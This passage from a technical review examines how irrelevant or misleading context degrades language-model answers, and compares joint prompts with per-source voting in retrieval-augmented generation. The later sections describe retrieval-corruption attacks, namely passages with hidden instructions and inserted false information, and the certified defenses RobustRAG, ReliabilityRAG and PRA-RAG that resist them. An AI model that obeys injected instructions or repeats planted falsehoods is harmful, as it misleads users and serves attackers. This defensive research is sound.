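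Intervening on the heads shows that they contribute to the copying. Copying made the wrong city more likely, but the correct city still ranked first on average in every condition. Entrainment of this size would matter mainly when the model is already unsure, or when the effects of several copied words add up.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact, and concluded that the heads were specific to each relation. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, which used 19 relations to search for heads in the same model. A set of 80 heads found on a mixture of relations reduced copying about as well as sets found for each relation separately. Heads that turned up repeatedly in the separate searches accounted for most of the benefit.

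*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the idea from single tokens to whole sentences. In six models, turning off a shared 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved the boost to a copied sentence. Average accuracy with a distracting statement in the prompt rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, while accuracy without one fell by 2.3 points.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that larger models showed weaker entrainment by related and false statements but stronger entrainment by irrelevant and random text. The paper compared models from two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with at most 13 billion parameters.

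### A sentence about computers and the capital of Germany

Copying explains why an irrelevant word becomes more likely, but not why the correct answer's logit falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues investigated that fall by placing different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and measuring the change in the logit of "Berlin".

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
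|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A logit drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth, relative to any token whose logit is unchanged. In this example, a longer sentence about computers lowered the logit nearly as much as a false statement about Germany did.

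The effect is smaller when averaged over many facts, because the logits of competing answers often fall too. The next table shows the average change in the correct answer's logit and in its lead over the strongest competing answer. The short text is a sentence of about 12 tokens, and the long text is a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100.

| Model | Logit, short text | Lead, short text | Logit, long text | Lead, long text |
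|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, the short text lowered the correct answer's score, but its closest rival shared most of that drop, so the text did little to change which scored higher. In Qwen, the short text helped the correct answer. The long text reduced the correct answer's lead over its rival in all five models.

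### What stays intact

Kukreja and colleagues then traced the information through the model. Besides attention, each layer has a component that works on one position at a time and adds facts associated with the word there, such as information about Germany at "Germany". It added essentially the same information when an irrelevant sentence came first, so the model had not lost what it had stored about Germany. It also added associations at "Computers".

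Some attention heads copied the identity of words such as "Computers" to the final position. When Kukreja and colleagues swapped the information at one earlier position and kept the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted toward the replacement word. But blocking these heads from attending to the irrelevant text barely changed the correct answer's logit in four of the five models and raised it by about 0.1 in Pythia, so copying can't account for most of the loss.

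Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to words that fit the question, such as a city when the question asks for a capital. They gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in the prompt. Although these heads largely ignored the unrelated text, the logit of the correct answer still fell.

A further experiment shows why good selection isn't enough. At the final position, Kukreja and colleagues blocked all the heads in the middle third of each model from reading the irrelevant text, which raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. When they instead replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text, four of the five models regained 41% to 90% of the lost logit, with Qwen again the exception. So the irrelevant text mostly affected these heads indirectly, probably because earlier layers had already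 altered the information that the heads read elsewhere.

This complicates the dilution explanation, under which irrelevant text shouldn't affect a head that ignores it. The effect of length doesn't fit well either. Kukreja and colleagues tested up to 300 tokens of irrelevant text, but the loss stopped growing at about 50. Simple dilution would have kept reducing the weight of the useful words.

### Intrusion heads

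To locate the harm more precisely, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head *h* on *N* pairs of prompts, with and without irrelevant text:

$$s_{\text{int}}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\left(0,\; d_h^{(i,\text{alone})} - d_h^{(i,\text{irrelevant})}\right)$$

*a_h* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *d_h* is how much the head's output directly adds to the correct answer's logit. A head scores high only if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the correct answer less than before. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama, the top 20 included none of the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities, but 20 randomly chosen heads would include only 0.7 of them on average, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the two groups are separate.

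They next split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The first part promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the second part contributed less than it had without the irrelevant text. In GPT-2 XL, a set of 20 such heads added 2.95 less to the correct answer's logit, and only 0.04 of that drop came directly from the irrelevant text.

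Attention that moves to irrelevant text must come from other parts of the prompt, so this could still be dilution. In Llama and Mistral, however, nearly all of it came from a marker at the start of the prompt, which carries no information about the question. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, a substantial share came from words that state what the question asks for, so dilution may explain more of the loss in those models.

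The direct contribution of intrusion heads also explains only part of the drop in the correct answer's logit. In Llama, the direct contribution of the 20 heads fell by 0.06, while the logit fell by 1.45. The rest of the drop must have come through other components or through the heads' effects on later layers.

### Restoring and masking

Kukreja and colleagues tested two repairs on arithmetic problems and on questions with added passages or medical abstracts, using four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The first repair replaced the whole running representation at the final position with its counterpart from a prompt without the irrelevant text. The second stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from reading the added context at the final position. They chose these heads once, using simple factual questions, and left out heads that also retrieve useful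 evidence. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered.

| Test | Clean final state | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA (several passages) | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

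The 97.6% is less impressive than it looks because, in Llama, the replacement took place at layer 30 of 32. By then the clean run had nearly finished computing its answer, so inserting its state largely inserts the answer. The result does show that the damage is at the final position by that layer, and that text elsewhere in the prompt can do little further harm. It offers no practical remedy, because a system that could run the clean prompt would use that answer directly.

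Masking is the more interesting result because it needs no clean run. Masking 20 heads recovered less than masking ten, probably because the larger set included heads that retrieve useful evidence. On HotpotQA, masking ten heads raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points with eight irrelevant passages, but changed it by only −4 to +4 points with four. The recovery for PubMedQA is also lower in the appendix, at 45.3% instead of 63.3%, where all the repairs are compared under the same conditions.

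It is also unclear why masking worked so well. On factual questions like those used to find the heads, the ten-head mask raised the correct answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009 with short irrelevant text and 0.015 with long, at most about 1% of the loss. Yet the same method recovered around half of the lost accuracy on the harder tests. The heads may matter more when a model works through a longer problem, but Kukreja and colleagues don't show this.

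### What the interventions establish

Measuring attention shows only which text a head attends to. Changing a head's input or output and rerunning the model shows whether the answer depends on it, so these interventions provide causal evidence, but they don't show that the harm begins in that head. Masking irrelevant text also increases the head's attention to the remaining text, because the weights must still sum to one.

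The choice of models is another limitation. Most of these experiments used base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Liu and Chu found that an irrelevant true statement lowered accuracy by 34.7 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 6.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Kukreja and colleagues tested the clean-state replacement on an instruction-tuned Llama and on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not run the same accuracy tests on these models with the ten-head mask. Nobody can run such experiments on the leading commercial models without access to their internals.

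The detailed tracing also used one short irrelevant text before a simple question. Kukreja and colleagues then tested something closer to a joint prompt, with an irrelevant text and a gold passage together. When they blocked intrusion heads from attending to both texts, the correct answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Masking only the irrelevant text leaves the gold passage available, but the program must first identify the irrelevant text, and a program that can do that could just delete the text.

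None of these studies compares putting a set of sources in one prompt with giving each source its own prompt. The basic experiment pairs a question with one irrelevant text. This most resembles a separate prompt whose source contains nothing useful, so separate prompts wouldn't remove this kind of interference.

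## What can be proved about voting across sources

Separate prompts are useful only if the program can combine their answers well. Probability theory shows how much voting helps when the voters' mistakes are unrelated. A simpler counting argument shows how many votes can be corrupted without changing the result, even if an attacker wrote the corrupted text.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

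$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

For three voters this is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384).

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 15 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

If *p* is above one half, accuracy approaches 100% as voters join. If it is below one half, adding voters makes the result worse.

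Sources are rarely equally good, however. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. This is well below the best voter alone, because the two weaker voters too often outvote it when it is right. For the vote to beat a 90% voter, the other two would each need to be right more than 75% of the time.

Weighting the votes solves this if the developer knows how accurate each source is. For independent voters choosing between two answers, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives 2.20 for the 90% voter and 0.41 for each of the others. The two weaker voters together can't outweigh the best one, so the weighted vote always matches the best voter's answer and is right 90% of the time. Estimating the weights requires a set of questions with known answers.

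With more than two possible answers, a voter can be useful even if it is right less than half the time. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, give the example of a model that answers 111 40% of the time and three other numbers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. With enough samples, 111 will almost certainly win the vote. A vote over unlimited samples from one prompt therefore returns the model's most probable answer, and it is right only if that answer is right.

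### When voters make the same mistakes

Condorcet's result depends heavily on independence. In a simple model of shared mistakes, all three voters give the same answer with probability *c*, as if they were a single voter, and otherwise they vote independently. The accuracy of the majority is then

$$c\,p + (1-c)\,P_3$$

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two voters' mistakes. At *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, voting is 84.8% accurate, which is half the improvement that independent voters would bring. At *c* = 1, voting brings no improvement.

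Other patterns of shared mistakes can make the majority vote less accurate than a single voter. Suppose each pair of the three voters gives the same wrong answer on a different 10% of the questions, while the third voter is right. Each voter is still right on 80% of the questions, but the majority is right on only 70%, because two voters are wrong on the other 30%.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.87% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. On a four-option question, two models that chose at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was also higher when both models were accurate, so using better models will not necessarily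 make the votes more independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote over 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. If their errors were independent, 15 voters that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95%. The comparison with the best model understates the value of voting, because a developer has to test the models on questions with known answers to find out which one is best.

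Combining models with different strengths can still improve accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Komiyama and colleagues report 90.0% for one model and 73.0% for another, each with unlimited voting, and 93.3% for a weighted combination. The competition has only 30 problems, so the combination solved one more than the better model, but the result illustrates how a weaker model can contribute if it is right where the stronger one fails.

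These studies compare different models, whereas per-source voting uses one model with different texts. The different texts may make the mistakes less alike, but the question and the model stay the same. Sources that copy from one another make the votes even less independent.

Shared mistakes can affect joint prompts too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes a model that receives answers from an outside system. Among outside systems with the same error rate, the most harmful is the one whose errors match the wrong answer the model already favors. So if a passage repeats the model's misconception, including better evidence in the same prompt may not correct the error.

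### When only one source has the answer

Suppose five sources return text and only one, the medical vocabulary, contains the answer. If two of the other four prompts produce the same wrong answer, they outvote the right one.

Abstention can prevent this. If the four prompts without evidence all abstain and the program ignores abstentions, the right answer wins with a single vote. This works only if the models abstain very reliably. In the MisleadQA experiments, Wang and colleagues told models to use only passages that applied to the question, and the models abstained on 77.9% of the out-of-scope passages. At that rate, four independent prompts would all abstain only 37% of the time.

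The right answer can still win the vote when the model fails to abstain on some passages, because the model sometimes answers correctly despite the passage. If the medical prompt gives the right answer and the other passages all point to the same wrong one, the rates Wang and colleagues measured under this instruction imply that the right answer would win outright about 60% of the time and tie another 30%.

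A model that abstains when its passages don't contain the answer would do better. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a small Llama model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it three true passages on unrelated subjects. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer 83.7% of the questions from memory. In a vote, such abstentions would keep prompts without relevant passages out of the count. Out-of-scope passages are harder to handle because they closely resemble an answer.

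Abstention can't help when the necessary facts are spread across sources, because every prompt may correctly abstain and leave no votes to count.

### A calculation with measured error rates

The MisleadQA results make it possible to estimate when separate prompts would help. Without any special instruction, the six models were right 98.7% of the time with the gold passage alone. On questions they could already answer, they were right 56.9% of the time with an out-of-scope passage and 18.0% with a false one.

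Suppose one of three prompts contains the gold passage and the other two contain out-of-scope passages. If the answers are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

$$0.987 \times (1 - 0.431^2) + 0.013 \times 0.569^2 \approx 0.81$$

The first term covers the cases where the gold prompt's answer is right and at least one other prompt's answer matches it. The second covers the rare cases where the gold prompt's answer is wrong and the other two are right. When the gold passage shared a prompt with one out-of-scope passage, the models were right 98.8% of the time, so the joint prompt is clearly better here.

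A program that ignores abstentions and breaks ties at random would score about 86% rather than 81%, because a right answer could sometimes win with one vote.

When some passages are false, the vote depends more on the mix of evidence. The next table shows how often at least three of five independent prompts would give the right answer.

| Prompts with gold passage | Prompts with misleading passage | Right if the others are out of scope | Right if the others are false |
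|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 2 | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 91% | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 78% | 15% |

With four gold prompts and one false prompt, the vote is almost always right. A joint prompt with one gold passage and one false passage gave the right answer only 77.1% of the time, and the rate fell to 58.9% when the false passage came first. Voting also has the advantage that the order of the sources doesn't matter.

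This comparison favors the vote, though, because the vote uses four gold passages and the joint prompt has only one. A joint prompt with all five passages would probably score much higher than 77.1%, since the model could use the agreement among four of them. Wang and colleagues did not test that prompt, or one with a single gold passage and two out-of-scope ones.

The independence assumption matters even more. Some questions are easy to get wrong with any misleading passage, so the answers to two out-of-scope prompts are probably correlated. If those two answers were always right or wrong together, the chance of a correct majority among three would fall from 81% to 57%. The averages also combine six models of very different quality, and no actual vote would draw each answer from such an average.

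The correct votes from prompts with out-of-scope passages also came mostly from the models' memory, so the vote would do worse on questions that a model can't answer without retrieval. But real sources may contain several different wrong answers, which would split the votes against the correct answer.

So majority voting helps mainly when most sources have the right evidence and a few are wrong. If a search usually finds one good passage among several near misses, a joint prompt is the better choice based on the MisleadQA rates.

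### What tampering does to a joint prompt

Someone may also have deliberately changed a source's text. Fasolino tested this by altering names or numbers, or adding negations, in up to three retrieved passages, then giving the model all the passages in a joint prompt. The "fooled" column shows how often the model answered a question correctly with the original text but not with the altered text.

| Passages altered | Fooled | Answers containing an altered value | Abstentions |
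|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Altering just one of the three passages caused a substantial loss, but in many of the failures the model abstained rather than repeating the false text. With all three passages altered, the model abstained more often and repeated the false values less often than with two altered.

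The study used only 37 different questions and one compressed model with 8 billion parameters. For one altered passage, the 95% confidence interval runs from 25.0% to 47.6%. How many alterations the program made also depended on the text, because it could change a number only in a passage that contained one. The rows therefore cover somewhat different questions and passages, which may account for part of the increase.

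Under attack, 57.6% of the answers that contained an altered value were also abstentions. For example, an answer might quote the false value and then state that the information was insufficient. A voting program that looks only for a name or number would count such an answer as a vote for the false value.

### How many corrupted votes a result can survive

Voting offers a guarantee here that a joint prompt can't. Suppose seven prompts support one answer and two support another. Corrupting one of the seven can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the original vote counts and at most *k* votes change, the new margin is at least

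$$v_1 - v_2 - 2k$$

The leader is certain to win if this is above zero. In the example, the leader starts ahead by seven to two. It still wins by at least five to four after any two votes are corrupted, but three corrupted votes can put it behind by four to five.

This is the simplest form of certified robustness. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, it doesn't require independent mistakes or any estimate of how accurate the voters are. The guarantee holds whether the corrupted text comes from an attacker, a faulty database or an outdated page. But it guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct.

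With three sources, one corrupted source cannot change the result of a unanimous vote, but it could change the result of a two-to-one vote. This guarantee for unanimous votes holds only if each source affects just one vote. In the KCMF column-matching experiments, two of the three prompts contained text from SNOMED CT, so a corrupted SNOMED CT could have overturned even a unanimous result.

Giving each source its own prompt means that an attacker who controls one source can affect only one vote, however many of its passages they corrupt. It gives less protection against an attacker who can place one passage in each of several sources, such as websites.

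Protecting against corrupted sources also conflicts with the remedy for minority evidence. If four sources abstain and one gives the right answer, a program that accepts a single vote gets the question right. But an attacker can prevent this by corrupting any one source. Making an abstaining source give a wrong answer produces a tie, and corrupting the source that had the evidence lets the attacker win. Requiring two matching votes would prevent a single corrupted source from winning, but it would also reject every answer that only one source supports.

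### RobustRAG

A plain vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which extends the guarantee to free text. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets a response for each group and combines the responses in a way that limits any single group's influence.

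In the keyword version, the program prompts the model to answer from each group or write "I don't know". The program then extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. The model writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without seeing the original passages.

To certify the result, the program works out which keywords an attacker could add or remove. Suppose a keyword is kept if it appears in at least two answers, and the attacker controls one passage. Words that appear in at least two answers from uncorrupted passages are always kept, and words that appear in none of them are always excluded, so the attacker can affect only words that appear in exactly one. The program generates a final answer for every possible combination of those words and certifies the result if all the answers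 are right. If there are too many combinations to check, it gives no guarantee.

In the decoding version, the separate prompts are used together to produce one answer, token by token. For each possible next token, the program adds up the model's probabilities across the prompts. A probability can't exceed 1, so a corrupted prompt can add at most 1 to any token's total. For short answers, the program picks the token with the highest total. For longer texts, it does this only if the token's lead over the second-highest total is at least *η*, and otherwise uses the token that the model would have chosen without retrieval. If the lead among the uncorrupted prompts is greater than *η* + *k*, *k* corrupted prompts can't change that token.

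Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question and allowed one to be corrupted. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters when each passage has its own prompt. "Certified" is the share of questions that the method is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the corrupted passage contains. The last two columns give accuracy under two actual attacks, one that hides instructions in the passage and one that inserts false information.

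| Questions and method | Clean | Certified | Hidden instructions | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, joint prompt | 61% | none | 1% | 9% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 31% | 59% | 60% |
| Natural Questions, joint prompt | 57% | none | 2% | 33% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 56% | 31% | 55% | 55% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 53% | 36% | 51% | 51% |

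The attacks nearly eliminated the joint prompt's accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, but barely affected RobustRAG. Its certified accuracy is much lower than its accuracy under attack because the certificate allows for the worst possible passage, and the attacks tested were weaker than that. Against a cleverer attacker, RobustRAG's accuracy should lie between the two figures. Each row covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

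On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where a plain majority vote is enough, certified accuracy was 69% and clean accuracy was 78%. Much of the difficulty with free text therefore seems to come from combining the answers. Yes-or-no tasks such as column matching should be easier to certify, as long as most of the prompts contain useful evidence.

Xiang and colleagues later added the option to put several passages in each group. Larger groups let the model combine facts but leave fewer votes. With Mistral-7B on clean RealtimeQA data, the decoding version with one passage per prompt was 7 points less accurate than a joint prompt. Groups of three eliminated the loss but weakened the guarantee, because ten passages then form only four groups, and two corrupted groups could tie with the other two.

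RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a joint prompt, because its ten prompts were short and the computer could process them together.

No grouping can guarantee the right answer if most of the useful passages are corrupted. With five of ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues point out that the same limit applies when few passages are useful. An answer that appears in only one passage can't be certified against corruption of that passage.

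### ReliabilityRAG

A vote over answers discards the passages once the model has read them, which is a disadvantage when the final answer needs detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the vote to select documents, then puts them together in one prompt.

The model first answers the question from each document separately. A second model compares every pair of answers and judges whether they contradict each other. The program searches for the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible. If several sets tie for largest, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents, on the assumption that top search results are harder for an attacker to corrupt. The language model then writes the final answer from the documents in this set.

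If the contradiction checks were perfect and more than half the documents were uncorrupted, the program would select exactly the uncorrupted ones. For imperfect checks, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let *m* be the number of uncorrupted documents, *ε*₁ the chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two of them, and *ε*₂ the chance of missing a contradiction between an uncorrupted document and a corrupted one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents be corrupted and that

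$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some constants *μ* between 0 and 1/2 and *δ* between 0 and 1. When the number of documents *k* is large enough, the chance of selecting any corrupted document is then at most about *e*^(−*O*(*k*)), which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as documents are added. With 8 uncorrupted documents, *ε*₁ must be below 6.25%, and with 80, below 0.625%. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used is 91.2% accurate on a standard test and 70.2% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests include other kinds of judgment, so the figures don't translate directly into *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, but they suggest that an error rate below 1% would be hard to achieve. The theorem gives no specific probability for the ten documents in the main experiments.

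The experimental results are better evidence for the method. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacked conditions, one of the ten contains hidden instructions. Natural Questions scores are percentages, and another model graded the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Test and method | Clean | Top-ranked document attacked | Tenth-ranked document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
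| Natural Questions, joint prompt | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, joint prompt | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG nearly matched the joint prompt on clean data, and its performance fell only slightly under attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG is largest for biographies, where a list of common keywords omits much of the documents' content. This suggests that a program can check the sources with separate prompts and still write the answer with a joint prompt.

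However, the selection step has the same weakness as other votes. If one document has the right answer and several others agree on a wrong one, the program removes the right document. Shen and colleagues also remove any document for which the model writes "I don't know". That helps with irrelevant search results, but it could discard a document with only half the evidence before the model can combine it with the other half in the final prompt.

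For larger searches, Shen and colleagues repeatedly sample small groups of documents and apply the same selection to the groups. In a test with 50 documents, they drew 20 groups of two and gave each document 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.6% on Natural Questions, both on clean data and when the attacker controlled the last document. The unchanged score is expected, because with these weights the last document would appear in only about 2% of runs. An attack on the top document, which is sampled often, lowered the score to 60.8%.

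### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) moves the vote to before the language model produces any answer. The method represents every subset of *n* texts from the *K* retrieved ones as a vector. It then looks for the smallest region, centered on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. The model receives a weighted average of the texts in the central subset.

The idea works only if most subsets contain no corrupted text. With *ε* corrupted texts, this means

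$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Tan and colleagues used eight texts and subsets of three, which gives 56 subsets. One corrupted text leaves 35 clean subsets, a majority, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee can't cover a question with two corrupted texts. Their main experiments had a corruption rate of 20%, or an average of 1.6 texts out of eight.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the vector, not the answer. If *R* is the radius of a region that still contains a majority of the subsets after any allowed corruption, the selected vector can move by an angle of at most 2*R*. Tan and colleagues compute an approximate version with a limit of three times the estimated radius. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, this limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) under one attack. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so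 the guarantee permits a large change in meaning. The theorem also doesn't rule out replacing one mountain's name with another, which could take only a small change in the vector.

PRA-RAG was nevertheless effective against the attacks in the experiments. The table covers an attack that inserts false passages, and its last column shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article.

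| Model, test and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions, joint prompt | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions, RobustRAG keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA, joint prompt | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA, RobustRAG keywords | 57% | 56% | 24% |
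| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA, PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA, joint prompt | 55% | 23% | 43% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA, RobustRAG keywords | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA, PRA-RAG | 50% | 49% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that PRA-RAG performed best overall. It was the most successful at blocking the attacker's answer, but with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack on both tests shown here and on a third, MS MARCO. A method can block the attacker's answer and still produce a different wrong answer or none at all. The paper also gives two different clean scores for PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, 38% and 49%, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

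PRA-RAG is faster because the language model generates only one answer. It averaged 6.0 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27.0 seconds for the keyword version of RobustRAG.

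## Direct comparisons of joint and per-source prompts

Voting has a clear advantage when someone has tampered with a source. But most systems work with untampered text, where the better design is the one that gives more correct answers for the same number of model calls.

### The comparison that would settle it

To find out, a researcher would run four arrangements on the same questions with the same retrieved text:

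| Evidence in each prompt | One call | Several calls and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | Single joint prompt | Repeated joint prompt |
| One source | Single-source prompt | Per-source vote |

With three sources, both votes would use three calls, so any difference between them would come from separating the evidence. Comparing the single joint prompt with the repeated one would show the effect of extra calls alone. A comparison with the best single-source prompt would show whether the other sources add anything.

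Most studies, like KCMF's all-in-one test, compare only a single joint prompt with some combination of separate ones. None of the studies below covers all four cells or compares the two kinds of vote.

For a fair comparison, the repeated joint prompt also needs to vary between calls. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dipper* that repeated samples of one prompt have limited diversity because they come from the same probability distribution. They gave each call a different instruction on how to reason, and three calls to a 1.5-billion-parameter model then outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Joint prompts could also use different reasoning instructions, or list the passages in a different order each time, while still including every passage.

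### Averaging probabilities

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, ran the model once for each retrieved document, mainly because the context windows of the time couldn't hold many documents. Instead of counting finished answers, their program averages the model's probabilities for the next token *y*, given the text so far *x*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} \lambda(d,x)\, p(y \mid d, x), \qquad \lambda(d,x) = \frac{e^{s(d,x)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s(d',x)}}$$

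The weight *λ* of a document *d* depends on *s*, the similarity between the vectors for *d* and the text. In practice the weights are nearly equal, since a document whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets only 11% more weight.

Averaging probabilities across sources can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose one document makes "yes" 90% probable and two others each make it 40% probable. A vote returns "no" by two to one, but with equal weights the average probability of "yes" is 57%. Averaging can therefore let a source with clear evidence outweigh sources that leave the model unsure, but it can do the same for a source that is confidently wrong.

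The table shows accuracy for Codex, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 era.

| Retrieved text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 73.6% |
| Ten documents in one prompt | 44.2% | 76.0% |
| Ten separate prompts, averaged | 44.7% | 76.8% |

The separate prompts score less than a point higher, which is close to a tie. Shi, Min and colleagues also took the joint-prompt figures from another team's paper, so the prompts may have differed in other ways.

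To check whether averaging many runs helps in itself, a control experiment averaged GPT-3 Curie's runs over random documents. The model became worse at predicting text, so the benefit depends on relevant documents. But the experiment didn't include a repeated joint prompt, which would show how much extra runs help when every run has all the relevant text.

The system *CONCORD* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted average for documents on a user's device and in the cloud that must stay isolated from one another, so the developer cannot combine them in a joint prompt.

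### Processing passages separately but answering from all of them

Parallel encoding falls between the two designs. The program runs the model over each passage in advance and stores the results that attention will need. When a question arrives, the model attends to all the stored passages at once, but it has read each passage without seeing the others. Reusing the stored results for every question saves a great deal of time.

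With an unmodified Llama 2 model, Yang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *APE*, found that parallel encoding, which processes passages separately, lowered scores on RAG tests by an average of 4.9%, even though it used 2 to 10 times as many passages. On tasks that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, scores fell by 49.0%. Their correction puts a shared prefix before all the passages, sharpens the attention weights and rescales the total attention to the passages. It kept 98% of the joint prompt's performance on RAG tests and 93% on learning from examples.

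That recovery may not extend to larger collections. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested the corrected method with 90 passages. On HotpotQA, a Mistral model scored 27 with that method and 64 with a joint prompt.

Their own method, PCED, runs one stream per passage and one with no passage. In the stream for passage *k*, each candidate token gets the score

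$$\hat{s}_k = (1+\beta)\,s_k - \beta\, s_0 + \gamma \log r_k$$

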